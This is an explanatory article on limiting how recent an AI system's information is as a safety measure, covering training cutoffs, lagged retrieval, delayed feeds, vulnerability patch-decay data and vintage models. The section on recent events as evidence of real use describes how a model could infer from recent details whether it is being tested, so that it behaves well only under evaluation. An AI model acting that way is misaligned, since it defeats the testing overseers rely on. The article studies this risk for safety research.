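# Limiting how recent an AI system's information is, as a safety measure

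## How AI systems get recent information, and how it can be limited

A recency limit is any rule that keeps an AI system from information newer than a set date or age. The rule can apply to the text a developer uses to build the system, the documents the system looks up while it works, or the data and software it can reach. Some limits exist for practical reasons. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, takes months to build, so its information ends some time before its release. A limit can also be a deliberate safety measure, based on the idea that some harmful acts require recent information and a system without it could not carry them out.

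Which dangerous abilities depend on new information, and whether withholding it works, probably varies from one danger to the next. Three dangers make useful test cases. The first is market manipulation, where an AI trading system moves prices by deception and may need to know what other traders are doing at that moment. The second is cyberattack, where an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks step by step with software tools) breaks in through either a known, unpatched vulnerability (a publicly disclosed software flaw that remains unfixed on some systems) or an undiscovered vulnerability (one nobody has reported yet). The third is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is, whether it is being tested or in real use, and what the date and circumstances are. This knowledge could let a model behave well only while its developers are watching.

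### What a model learns in training

Developers train a language model in phases. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest phase, they adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of documents. Later, smaller phases, called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions and do tasks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the same order in *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a system card (a developer's report on how it trained and tested a model). Anthropic first trained the model on web pages, public and private datasets and text from other models, then used "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" to turn it into an assistant.

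The training cutoff is the developer's stated end date for the text in a model's training data. It usually stays the same for the life of the model. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMLagBench* that further training is often impractical for a large model and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new data damages what the model learned before. Major updates are therefore rare, and users wait for the next release.

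A developer can produce this side effect deliberately by setting an early training cutoff, which means picking a date and dropping every newer document. Nobody else can do this to a finished model, though a customer can choose an older one and a government could impose a date on developers. The limit lasts only while the developer controls the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). If the company publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can train the model further on newer text.

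The cutoff date has to hold in every phase of training, which is difficult. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market about the model Claude Opus 5, lists more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. The text includes web pages, licensed datasets, chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, data from employees' use of internal models, and synthetic text from other models. Anthropic collected some of the data as late as July 2026, the month it released the model on the European market. Yet Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model's standing instructions, gives May 2026 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge.

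A crawler can collect a web page ten years after it was written, so the collection date is only the latest possible date of writing. Chats used for training are as recent as the day they took place. Text generated by a newer model can also pass that model's knowledge to a model that was meant to have an earlier cutoff. If a developer applies an early cutoff only to web pages, the model can still learn more recent information from these other sources. This is one reason why a model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it actually knows a given subject, can differ from its stated cutoff.

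Old training text can also do harm without anyone noticing. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, an indirect question about whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per deciliter in factory workers requires intervention. The European Union had adopted that value as its biological limit in February 2024. The model answered from older American workplace standards, which have higher and less protective thresholds, and gave no sign that its information might be out of date. The study puts the model's likely cutoff at October 2023. A cutoff set early on purpose, as a safety measure, would produce the same kind of error.

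### Retrieval, live feeds and tools

The usual way to give a model newer information is retrieval, which means looking up documents while answering and placing them in the model's input. The model's weights do not change. When a question seems to call for current facts, the model writes a search query, and ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the conversation, where the model reads them as it reads the user's question. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for one such service, says it provides "direct access to real-time web content" and covers every Claude model.

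The matching limit is lagged retrieval, in which the system searches an index or snapshot that is deliberately older than the live web. Whoever runs the index can impose this limit, whether that is the search provider, the model's developer, or a customer with its own document store. A customer who pays to use a standard search tool may be unable to. Anthropic's tool has settings for the number of searches, permitted and forbidden websites, and the user's location, but none for the date of the material. Each result does include the date the site was last updated, so the data needed for a date limit is already available.

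Lagged retrieval does not remove what the model learned in training, and the training cutoff may well be later than the snapshot. It also fails if the agent can reach the web another way, such as through a browser. Live search, in turn, does not guarantee that a model uses current information. Pęzik and colleagues point out that the model may fail to recognize that a question depends on the date, or may get incomplete results.

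Some systems receive new data without searching for it. A live feed is a stream of items, such as market prices or security alerts, that software passes to the model as they appear. A delayed feed passes each item on only after a fixed wait. The exchange or company that sells the data can impose the delay, and so can the firm that operates the AI system. The delay does not affect other sources of the same data, such as web search. For example, one sample request in Anthropic's search documentation asks the model to look up the current share prices of Apple and Google and work out which has the better price-to-earnings ratio. If a firm delays its price feed but leaves web search on, the search results might be more recent than the feed.

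Tools are a less obvious source of recent material. An agent with a command line can install a software package published minutes earlier and run its code, even if the model has never read about it. A waiting period limits this by allowing new items to be used only after they have been public for a set time. The operator can set the period in the software that installs packages, or an organization can keep its own store of approved packages and delay adding new versions. A waiting period doesn't restrict what an agent reads, so the agent could still find the announcement of a new package through search and, unless something else prevents it, copy the code by hand.

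### What people type in

The remaining route, and the simplest, is for people to give the model recent information directly. Users paste in news articles, attach reports and mention what happened yesterday, and developers can add recent facts to the model's instructions. In the November 2026 version of its instructions for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that it released two other Claude models on June 9, 2026, suspended access to them three days later to comply with American export controls, and restored access on July 1. These events all fall after the model's cutoff, and Anthropic adds that the model knows about them "only from this notice." A few sentences were enough to update the model on that one subject. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also includes the current date and instructs the model to direct users to web search for anything that may have changed.

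None of the four limits covers this route. An operator can refuse attachments, or let a model work only on files that someone has checked, but no software can reliably determine a fact's age from the sentence that states it. The users of a public chatbot decide how recent its information is. A closed system that processes a fixed set of records is much easier to restrict to old information.

### Why a training cutoff is rarely enough

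The routes combine in a way that a small formula makes plain. For a given subject, let $T$ be the training cutoff, $R$ the date of the newest document that retrieval can return, $\delta$ the delay on a live feed, $P$ the date of the newest information that anyone pastes in, and $t$ the present. The newest information available to the system then has the date

$$D = \max(T,\; R,\; t-\delta,\; P).$$

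Tightening one limit moves $D$ back only if no other open route is just as fresh. (A route that a system lacks simply drops out of the formula.)

Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as the model's training cutoff and September 1, 2026 as its release date, so its training data was about two months behind at release. With web search switched on, $R$ equals $t$, so $D$ is today, and it would still be today if Anthropic had stopped the training text at 2020. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has the same June cutoff, so its training data was more than four months behind at release. Web search closes that gap too. If an administrator disables web search for an organization, the June cutoff matters again for anything that users do not supply themselves.

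Other developers follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026, and support for web search, file search and computer use. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model debuted on September 3, four months after the cutoff. For an older model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Google's *Gemini models* lists a cutoff of January 2025 and a latest update in November 2025, again with search available. A ten-month gap in training text does little to restrict a model's information when the model can read current news.

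The formula accounts for the date of the newest item but not for how much the model has absorbed. A model that trained on thousands of discussions of a new programming technique will probably use it better than a model that reads about it on a single web page in the middle of a task. An early cutoff might therefore weaken a model somewhat even with live search on. Experiments are needed to measure this effect, which may differ for trading, hacking and self-knowledge.

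### Topic filtering and network isolation

People easily confuse recency limits with topic filtering, which removes material on a dangerous subject from the training data, whatever its date. A developer worried about biological weapons might remove papers on how to make viruses more transmissible, whether they were published in 1995 or last month, but keep last month's football results. An early cutoff would remove everything from last month, including the football results, and keep the 1995 papers. In its training summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes filtering and blocking of illegal content, which depends on what a document contains rather than its age.

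Developers also apply topic rules after training. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes safeguards that send many queries about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. A topic rule can target a dangerous method that has been in textbooks for decades, whereas a recency limit of a few months or years would not restrict it.

A training cutoff and a topic filter are most similar when the topic itself is new. The forum post *We need a global training cutoff of April 2026* proposes a cutoff for all developers, mainly to keep accounts of an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face out of future models. A topic filter would try to find and remove those accounts. The cutoff would exclude them without anyone having to identify them, but it would also exclude everything else from after April 2026.

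Network isolation limits what a system can reach and act on by cutting it off from the internet or from other machines. *Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI's safety documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes separate settings for network access and web search. Commands that the agent runs have no network access by default. Web search returns pages from a stored index by default, but a user can switch it to live results while the commands stay offline. The agent can then read what someone published today, even though it cannot open its own connection to an outside server.

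An isolated AI system can still have access to recent material. In the cloud version of Codex, a setup phase can go online to install the software a project needs. The agent then works offline by default, but the packages on its machine may have been released that morning.

An effective network barrier stops an AI agent from attacking outside computers through any flaw, old or new, whereas a recency limit can at best keep the agent from learning about recently disclosed flaws. The agent can still try older flaws on any machine it can reach.

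## Theory: when new information is what makes an ability dangerous

A recency limit acts on one property of an AI system, the age of its newest information. Making that information older prevents harm only if four conditions hold together:

1. The harmful act needs information that is new.
2. The information loses most of its value before the delay ends.
3. The system cannot work the information out for itself or get it another way.
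4. The limit does not slow defenders as much as it slows attackers.

Suppose a building changes its door code every Monday. A thief who learns each code a week late never gets in, as long as he cannot guess the new code and the guards still receive it on time. The delay hardly matters if he only needs the floor plan, because the plan will still be accurate next year.

### Lasting skills and short-lived information

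Many dangerous skills rely on information that stays useful for years. A model that learned programming from code written before 2020 can still write a malicious program, because programming languages and operating systems change slowly. Long-published laboratory methods also remain useful, so withholding them requires restricting information by topic rather than by date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of making text models less knowledgeable about biohazards.

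Much of what criminals now ask AI for is also old knowledge. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), a summary of the telecom company's yearly report on data breaches, found that attackers mostly used AI to build malware for well-known techniques. In the median case, 55 known pieces of malware already used the same technique. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware involved techniques with at most one known example. These figures suggest that removing the last year of text would have affected little of this activity. They don't prove that new information is useless to attackers, who may have chosen old techniques because current models handle them well.

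Market prices, orders waiting on an exchange and newly disclosed software flaws are more like the door code. They are valuable until other people react to them.

Some new information stays useful for a long time, such as a laboratory method published last month. A rolling delay, which releases each item to the AI system after a set wait, only postpones the use of such information. A 90-day delay gives the authorities 90 days to prepare, but the method is just as useful afterward. A fixed cutoff date keeps the method out of the system for as long as developers leave the date unchanged.

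### A delay on satellite images

A case from outside AI shows that the conditions do not always occur together. Planet Labs is an American company whose satellites photograph most of the Earth's land about once a day. Al-Monitor's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) reported that during the war with Iran, the company delayed the release of its images of the region, first by 96 hours and then by two weeks. Customers can usually see them within hours. The company wanted to stop adversaries from using the images to target allied personnel and civilians.

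Troops and vehicles move, so a picture of them soon loses its value for targeting. Sam Lair, a nonproliferation researcher interviewed in CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), thought holding images back for two weeks was enough to solve the problem, and doubted the case for the indefinite hold that followed in April. But Iran had its own satellite data, and several news outlets reported that it also received imagery from China and targeting data from Russia. There was no evidence that Iranian forces had used American commercial images.

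The delay certainly affected journalists and investigators. One of them, Benjamin Strick, told CJR that independent checking matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people still dispute what happened. Even the original four-day delay covered that period. The images probably lost their military value in time, but the delay did little against an adversary with other suppliers, and it hindered the people checking official accounts.

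### Two worked examples

The numbers in the next two examples are illustrative. Suppose that a software company announces a flaw and releases a fix on the same day. Owners then repair their machines at a steady rate, so that the average machine stays open to attack for $\mu = 30$ days. The share still exposed after $d$ days is

$$S(d) = e^{-d/\mu}.$$

An attacker whose information is 7 days old finds about 79% of the machines still exposed. At 30 days the share is 37%, and at 90 days it is 5%.

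For a trading signal, meaning a pattern in the data that helps to predict the next price movement, it is easier to work with the half-life $h$, the time in which the signal loses half its value. The share of the value left after a delay $d$ is

$$V(d) = 2^{-d/h}.$$

If the half-life is one day, a 15-minute delay leaves about 99% of the value. If it is one second, the same delay lasts 900 half-lives and leaves practically none.

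Both formulas describe exponential decay, and a mean of 30 days corresponds to a half-life of about 21 days. The share of value that remains depends only on the ratio of the delay to the half-life. Cutting the value to 5% always takes about 4.3 half-lives. That is 90 days for the software flaw, a little over four days for the slow trading signal and about four seconds for the fast one, so no single delay suits all three.

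In the earlier formula, $d = t - D$. If the model's training cutoff was four months ago and it has no other source of information, an attacker would find fewer than 2% of machines still exposed. With live web search, $d$ is zero and the share is 100%.

### What happens when patching is uneven

Real data contradict the steady repair rate, which was assumed for convenience. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) covers more than a billion records from over 10,000 organizations, where each record is one flaw on one machine. The paper measures time from when CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, adds a flaw to its public list of those that attackers are known to use. The share still open in 2025 compares with the formula as follows.

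| Days elapsed | Formula, mean of 30 days | Measured in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 79% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 39% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 5% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 0.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 0.0005% | 9.0% |

The formula is roughly right for a month, but after that it greatly underestimates how many records stay open. It predicts that fewer than 3,000 of the 527 million would still be open after a year, whereas Qualys counted about 47 million. The flaws that owners did fix took 36.5 days on average, so the 30-day mean doesn't explain the gap. Half of those fixes took 13 days or less, and a minority took far longer.

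Owners patch some machines quickly and forget about others. *Patching, Fast and Slow*, an analysis by the security research firm Cyentia, gives a half-life of 36 days for flaws on Microsoft systems and 369 days for flaws on network appliances. At those rates, a 90-day delay would leave about 18% of the Microsoft flaws open but 84% of those on appliances. Even using a separate half-life for each type of machine doesn't make the formula fully accurate. About 15% of flaws on Microsoft systems remained after a year, whereas a steady 36-day half-life would have left less than 0.1%.

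The share of flaws left open also depends on which flaws are counted. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* reports an overall half-life of 159 days in an older dataset from more than 500 firms, which would leave 68% open after 90 days. That figure covers flaws in general, including those no attacker is using, which owners have less reason to fix quickly. The rate also changes from year to year. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that the share open after 28 days rose from 27% in 2024 to 35% in 2025 because the number of flaws to fix grew faster than the capacity to fix them.

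A better curve lets the repair rate fall over time. In their study of the life cycle of software flaws, Lidestri and Rowe found that a Weibull distribution fitted well. It has the form

$$S(d) = e^{-(d/\lambda)^k},$$

where a value of $k$ below 1 means that the longer a flaw has stayed open, the less likely its owner is to fix it tomorrow. With $k = 0.32$ and $\lambda = 24$ days, the curve gives 35%, 22%, 15% and 9% for the last four rows of the table, close to the measured shares. It is too low for the first week, at 51%.

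This long tail weakens recency limits more than the table suggests. An attacker under a permanent delay can use every flaw older than the delay, so their opportunity depends on the total time that machines stay exposed after the delay has run out. Under the steady-rate formula, 5% of total exposure time falls after day 90. Joining the measured points with straight lines instead puts roughly half of the first year's exposure after day 91. By this estimate, a 90-day delay would remove only about half of the opportunity, compared with 95% under the formula.

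An attacker who wants to break into one particular server faces a real obstacle if it has only a 5% chance of being exposed. But a criminal who will take any victim can try 100 machines, and if each has an independent 5% chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one is exposed exceeds 99%.

The formula also assumes that attackers learn of a flaw from its public announcement. Of 52 prominent flaws that Qualys followed in detail, attackers had used half before disclosure. The company chose those flaws because their records were complete, which probably favors famous cases, so the proportion may not hold for flaws in general. Still, withholding public announcements cannot stop an attacker who finds a previously unknown flaw without them.

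### Other sources and slower defenders

An AI system may be able to reconstruct information that a limit withholds. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers safety cases, which are organized arguments that a system is safe enough to use. One type of claim in them is that a system is "knowledge-limited", meaning it "cannot access or infer information beyond its authorised or trained data domain." This claim is demanding because it rules out inference as well as access. According to the paper, claims about limited capability need inspection of the mechanism or testing by someone who tries to defeat it.

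Suppose that the system has a chance $q$ of finding the information despite the limit. The expected share of the value that it keeps is then

$$q + (1-q)\,S(d).$$

With $q = 0.3$ and a 90-day delay, that is about a third, even if machines follow the steady-rate formula. A longer delay cannot bring it below 30%. For a software flaw, $q$ could be high for an agent that can download the fix, since comparing the repaired program with the old version may reveal the flaw. In markets, a manipulator knows its own orders without any data feed.

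Limiting how recent an AI system's information is can also slow defenders. According to Qualys, organizations in 2025 fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws, about 12% of the total, before CISA listed those flaws as exploited. They did this by acting early on new warnings. If defenders rely on AI tools that get those warnings late, they will take longer to fix flaws.

The steady-rate formula gives a sense of how much slowing is too much. If attackers start $d$ days after disclosure and the average repair takes $m$ days, the expected time that each machine spends open to attack is

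$$E = m\,e^{-d/m}.$$

With no limit and a 30-day average repair time, $E$ is 30 days. A 30-day delay that affects only attackers reduces it to 11 days. But if the delay also raises the average repair time to 60 days, $E$ becomes 36 days, which is worse than no limit. The break-even point is a repair time of about 53 days. This calculation favors the limit because it assumes that the limit applies to all attackers. Attackers who use an AI system without the limit, or no AI at all, start on the first day and benefit from every delay in repairs.

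*It Is Rude to Ask a Sensor Its Age-of-Information* (Crosara, Laurenti and Badia, 2023) examines a similar conflict in communications engineering. A transmitter sends regular updates to a legitimate receiver, and an eavesdropper captures some of them. Sending less often makes the information staler for both. Crosara and colleagues look for the sending rate that best balances keeping the receiver up to date against keeping the eavesdropper out of date. An operator who sets a recency limit faces the same trade-off when attackers and defenders share one source, and can avoid it only by giving defenders separate, faster access.

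### Recent events as evidence of real use

New information can also be dangerous because it adds to a model's situational awareness, helping it work out whether it is being tested, as well as because of what a system can do with it, as with prices and software flaws. Developers prepare most tests in advance, so a test is unlikely to include accurate details of an earthquake that happened that morning. A model that comes across many such details, all consistent with each other, has good reason to think that it is in real use. The 2026 forum post *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* argues that a model with harmful aims could pass every test by behaving well except on the rare occasions when it is confident that it is in real use.

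Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the argument precise. If $E$ is a set of recent details,

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid E)}{P(\text{test}\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid \text{real})}{P(E\mid \text{test})} \times \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{test})}.$$

For example, a model might start at even odds that a conversation is real use rather than a test. If details about recent events appear in 20% of real conversations and 1% of tests, seeing them raises the odds of real use to 20 to 1, or about 95%. Keeping recent events from the model would remove that evidence. An old training cutoff might help even when a user pastes in the news, because the model has less background for checking whether the news is genuine.

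How much this achieves depends on how developers build their tests. OpenAI describes one approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It takes recent real conversations, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. Such tests contain recent events about as often as real use does, so the ratio in the formula falls toward 1 and recent details give the model little evidence about whether it is being tested. Old-looking material doesn't fully hide the difference between tests and real use either. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could separate test prompts from real ones in Llama 3.3 70B. A model that can use the same differences doesn't need recent information to tell the two apart.

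A recent document can also lead a model to think it is probably being tested. Suppose a model is convinced that the year is 2024 and receives a document dated October 2026. It concludes that the document was made up for a story or a test. Say it expects such a document in 0.1% of real conversations, from people writing fiction, and in 1% of tests. If it started with even odds between real use and a test, it now puts the chance of real use at about 9%. The earlier model became convinced by the same document that it was in real use, and the two models differ only in what they believe about the date. The forum post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes Google's model reasoning about the actual present as if it were a complicated hypothetical.

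The obvious remedy is to tell the model the date, and developers often do so in instructions hidden from users. However, *Dating the Model* (2026), a study that varied only the date in those instructions, reports that the date affects how models perform on standard tests. Telling the model the date may also leave some of its assumptions about time unchanged.

Evidence for that comes from *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), which used two methods to measure which year a model treats as the present. One was to ask for the current year. The other was to give the model openings such as "In 1960 there" and find the year at which its continuations switch from "was" to a present or future verb. In 13 models without post-training, that year was on average within about 10 months of the end of the training data.

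Van Adrichem and colleagues then told models that it was a different year. The models named the new year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by their verb choices shifted to match only 1.7% of the time. Further training on text with shifted years moved the implied year to the target in only one of eight models. A developer who sets an early cutoff may therefore get a model that states the right date but still writes as though it were years earlier. However, choosing a verb is very different from deciding whether a situation is a test, and the 13 models were small by current standards, with at most 20 billion weights.

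The danger of a model mistaking reality for a test depends on how the model acts in tests. A model that hides harmful aims would have reason to behave well all the time, but a model without such aims might take less care with a real patient's records or a real company's money because it thinks nothing is at stake. It would be safest if a model accepted how much time has passed but didn't know what happened in that time, and an early cutoff alone doesn't produce that.

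### Predictions

If this account is right, evidence from models, markets and existing delays should show several things.

- Vintage models, which learn only from text written before a chosen past date, should keep general abilities such as reasoning and learning from examples. If they lose these too, an early cutoff restricts much more than recent facts, and costs much more.
- A model's knowledge of events should drop at its effective cutoff, and its forecasts should get worse the further ahead they reach. Where there is no drop, either the limit leaks or the model can infer what it was not told.
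- Agents should do worse on known flaws disclosed after their training cutoff, and recover much of the difference when they can read the public description. The cutoff date by itself should have little effect on how well they find undiscovered vulnerabilities.
- A delayed price feed should ruin trading strategies that depend on signals lasting seconds and barely affect those that depend on signals lasting days. Manipulation that works through false rumors or the trader's own orders should often survive.
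- Removing recent text about AI from training should make models worse at telling tests from real use. If it makes no difference, they are relying on other clues.
- Earlier cutoffs should produce more date disbelief, the refusal to accept that the present is later than the training data suggests, and some of it should remain even when the instructions give the correct date.
- Existing delays should cost defenders least where they have their own, faster access to the information.

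## Models trained only on old text: which abilities survive

Training a model on old text and testing it is the most direct way to find out which abilities a model loses with an early training cutoff. In the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, Owain Evans proposed such models mainly as a way to check AI methods against history. For example, experimenters could ask a model trained only on text up to 1989 to reinvent the web, and they would already know what a good answer looks like. The cutoff could be as recent as 2019 or, with much more difficulty, as early as 200 AD.

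Evans expected the supply of text to be a serious problem, since a large model might need 50 trillion words. The problem is less serious for recent cutoffs, because a developer who stopped at 2021 would keep most of the scientific papers, statistics and encyclopedias, and would mainly lose casual web pages and social media posts. Training a leading model could also cost more than $200 million. To reduce this cost, Evans suggested training one model on text up to 2021 and then making two copies. One copy would make further passes over the old text while the other trained on newer text. A developer could then have a restricted and an unrestricted version without paying for the shared training twice.

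Evans also described training a model on text from all periods, with each document labeled by date, and then asking it to answer as of a given year. The recent information would still be in the weights, so this isn't a true vintage model and would be a poor safety measure.

### talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) chose a cutoff at the end of 1930. Works published up to then were in the public domain in the United States. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb, a large filtered collection of web pages.

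The two models performed similarly on tests of core language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered roughly halved the gap.

Poor scanning probably explains part of the remaining performance gap. Texts from 1930 were published on paper, so software had to read every page from a scan, and older software makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues trained models on scanned and human-typed versions of the same old texts. With equal computation, the model trained on raw scans achieved only 30% of the performance of the model trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts, which training on old text is meant to exclude.

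A model with a 2015 cutoff would hardly have this problem, because so much of its text would be digital from the start. The twin models' training texts also differ in their mix of subjects, and the project's documentation, published under the name talkie-lm, warns against attributing every difference between the models to time. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much the early cutoff itself reduces a model's abilities.

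The language of the test questions can put a vintage model at a disadvantage. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several models on HellaSwag, in which a model reads the start of an everyday scene and picks the most plausible of four continuations. They removed scenes that depend on knowledge from after 1800, then had a Claude model rewrite some of the rest in 1800s prose, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including results for their own model, TypewriterLM.

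| Model | Text up to | Original | Modern topics removed | Rewritten in old prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 1930 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Removing modern topics made little difference, but changing the questions' style reduced Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie from 15 points to less than 2. Nearly all of the reduction came from Qwen3-4B scoring lower, because part of a modern model's score on the ordinary test reflects its familiarity with modern prose. Talkie isn't much better than it first seemed. The rewriting may have made some questions harder, but that should have lowered the vintage models' scores too.

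talkie is still a weak model by any current standard. On the original HellaSwag it is about level with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with an eighth as many parameters. It is not even especially good on its own period. Luo and colleagues asked the conversational version about 719 historical events from before its cutoff, and it gave the right year and correct details for 34.5% of them. *Chronologic*, a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found something similar. According to *Chronologic* (2026), recent reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, got more than 90% on its fill-in-the-blank and knowledge questions. talkie was not a strong performer when it had to write its own answers.

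Levine and colleagues planned to follow the 13-billion-parameter talkie with a larger model in the summer of 2026, at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

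### Learning to program from a few examples

talkie's training text predates the digital computer, although some later facts leaked in. This makes programming a good test of whether a model can pick up a skill that did not exist before its cutoff.

Levine and colleagues tested pairs of vintage and modern models of several sizes on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. Each model had 100 tries at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if any try was correct.

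The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, whose web text included code. They improved slowly with size, but every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues thought this suggested some understanding of inverse functions. That may be right, but a model given 100 tries can also succeed by making small edits until one works.

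In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) took the results to mean that a language model from the 1930s can't learn Python, "not really," though a smart person from the 1930s could without any problem. His claim about the model reasonably describes what talkie can learn from a handful of examples in a prompt, but a developer who wants a model to program would train it to do so.

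### Teaching both twins to repair software

Ricardo Olmedo of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems fine-tuned both twins, meaning he trained them further on a narrower set of examples. He trained each on 100,000 transcripts of AI agents repairing modern software, using the same training recipe. He published the resulting models as *talkie-1930-coder* and *talkie-web-coder* under the username ricdomolm.

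The test was a version of SWE-bench Verified with 446 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a real problem report from an open-source project and must change the code so that the project's automatic checks pass.

| Model | Tasks solved in each run, out of 446 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 model | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 4.48% ± 0.69 points |
| Web model | 31, 23, 23 | 5.75% ± 1.04 points |

The error margins are standard deviations of the scores across runs. The averages differ by 1.27 points, or fewer than six tasks, and the 1930 model's two best runs equaled the web model's two worst.

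The true difference is uncertain because there were so few runs. A 95% interval calculated from these counts by Welch's method runs from about 1 point in favor of the 1930 model to about 3.4 points in favor of the web model. At the upper end, the web model would solve about three-quarters more tasks. The interval also leaves out some uncertainty, because it reflects repeated tests of one fine-tuned copy of each twin, and repeating the fine-tuning might have produced somewhat different models. The results therefore don't establish whether the web model is better or the two are equal.

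Both scores are very low. Olmedo (2025), in *mini-coder*, reports that a modern model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 18.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and one with 4 billion scored 26.8%, after training on 400,000 transcripts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 74.2% with the same simple agent software that the twins used, according to *SWE-TRACE* (2026). The web twin did much worse than far smaller modern models, so something other than an early cutoff must be limiting it. If the same weakness limits the 1930 model, it could hide an advantage that the web twin would otherwise have, so scores this low are a poor way to compare the two.

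The result still matters for recency limits, because pretraining had taught the 1930 model almost nothing about computers. With only a few examples in its prompt, talkie could barely write one line of Python. After fine-tuning, it fixed between 16 and 23 problems from real software projects in every run, so nearly all of that skill must have come from the transcripts. A developer who sets an early pretraining cutoff but uses recent material in post-training can end up with a model that has recent skills.

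### How much can later training add?

In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) skipped pretraining altogether. They started with models that had random weights and trained them only on worked answers, using about 3.2 million question-and-answer pairs for the mathematics models and about 2.6 million for the programming models.

A programming model with 14 billion parameters scored 51% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters scored 43% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition for school students. Models with ordinary pretraining did better by 8% to 20%. Pretraining with less than 0.1% of the usual computation closed up to 84% of the remaining gap.

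Hassid and colleagues don't think such models are generally capable. They argue that post-training on this scale fits a model to the kinds of tasks it will be tested on, and that the model often fails on very different tasks. A model with an early pretraining cutoff might therefore learn a new skill well enough to use it in familiar situations, but perform badly in unusual ones.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives a more pessimistic account of what post-training can add. When models finished pretraining with weak skills in retrieval (here, finding the relevant information in a text) and reasoning, a short period of post-training did not fix these weaknesses. Fine-tuning the whole model worked only if it lasted about as long as pretraining, which makes it effectively more pretraining. The paper recommends that developers mix reasoning examples into pretraining from an early stage.

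These findings are compatible if the outcome depends on the amount of later training. A model can learn a great deal from millions of worked answers, but a short course of training cannot make up for missing foundations. Hassid and colleagues point out that post-training at leading companies now uses up to hundreds of billions of tokens, about as many as the entire pretraining of GPT-3. An early pretraining cutoff would probably do little to stop a company with those resources from teaching a model a new skill. It might be more of an obstacle for an outsider who downloads a published model and can afford only a small amount of fine-tuning.

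A model needs less text to learn a new skill when it already knows related things. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) describes attempts to teach existing models Gleam and MoonBit, two programming languages that were almost absent from their training text. Examples in the prompt helped least, fine-tuning on pairs of descriptions and programs helped more, and further pretraining on code files and documentation generally helped most. The further pretraining used 13.7 million tokens for MoonBit and 28.3 million for Gleam, which is about a ten-thousandth of the text that talkie was trained on. These models already knew other programming languages, so they had much less to learn than talkie did. Most recent techniques similarly build on things that a model with a cutoff a few years ago would already know.

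Keeping the post-training material as old as the pretraining text takes effort. Levine and colleagues fine-tuned talkie on etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias to avoid modern influence, but also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. An earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles after this process.

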